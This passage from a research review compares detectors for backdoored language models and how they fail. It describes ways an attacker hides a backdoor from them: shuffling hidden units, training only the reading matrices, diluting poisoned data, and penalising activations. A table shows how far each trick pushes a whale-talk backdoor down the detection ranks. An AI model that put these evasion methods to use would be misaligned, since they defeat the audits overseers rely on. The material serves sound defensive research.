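WeightWatch is unreliable without the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the suspect model's own weights, the method still caught every triggered prompt for two of the five competition models. For another, it caught only 6.7% of triggered prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%.

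Comparing a suspect model with a second model cannot reveal a behaviour that both share. If developers plant a backdoor during pre-training, as with the Latin trigger that switches a model's language, every later version may inherit it, and comparing two of those versions would show little or no difference. A detector based on trusted inputs doesn't have this problem. But both kinds of detector can fail if the trigger is common in the benign text, because they then learn to treat it as normal.

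A difference between two models is also not always a backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each of their five backdoored models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. They then looked for words that reveal what fine-tuning had changed. For one backdoor that removes refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Neither WeightWatch nor activation-matched fine-tuning has been tested with this kind of control. The low scores of some near misses in the Harry Potter family of tests partly make up for this, since those models had seen similar prompts with normal answers.

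Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested ways of hiding a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales. The table shows how high a whale word ranked among 72,558 words when they compared the suspect model with its base model.

| What they compared | Original backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Hidden units shuffled | Only "reading" matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
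| Average activations on ordinary text | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling the hidden units leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes its weights look very different from the base model's. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream leaves the ones that write to it unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test WeightWatch as a detector, but they used the same kind of directions, so both tricks should work against it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the shuffling attack and note that the unusually large weight change would itself be suspicious.

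An attacker may not need a trick if the poison is a small part of a large fine-tuning set. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that the largest weight changes would then mostly reflect the legitimate data. For the models that Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned, half of the training examples contained the complete trigger or one of its alternatives.

Activation-matched fine-tuning doesn't depend on how the weights are arranged, so an attacker would have to change the activations to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Harry Potter model by adding a penalty that pulled its activations towards the anchor's on near misses and ordinary prompts. With the mildest penalty, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. With the strongest penalty, the backdoor worked on 13% and the group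 fell to 86th.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. But a backdoor that works half the time could still do harm, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it.
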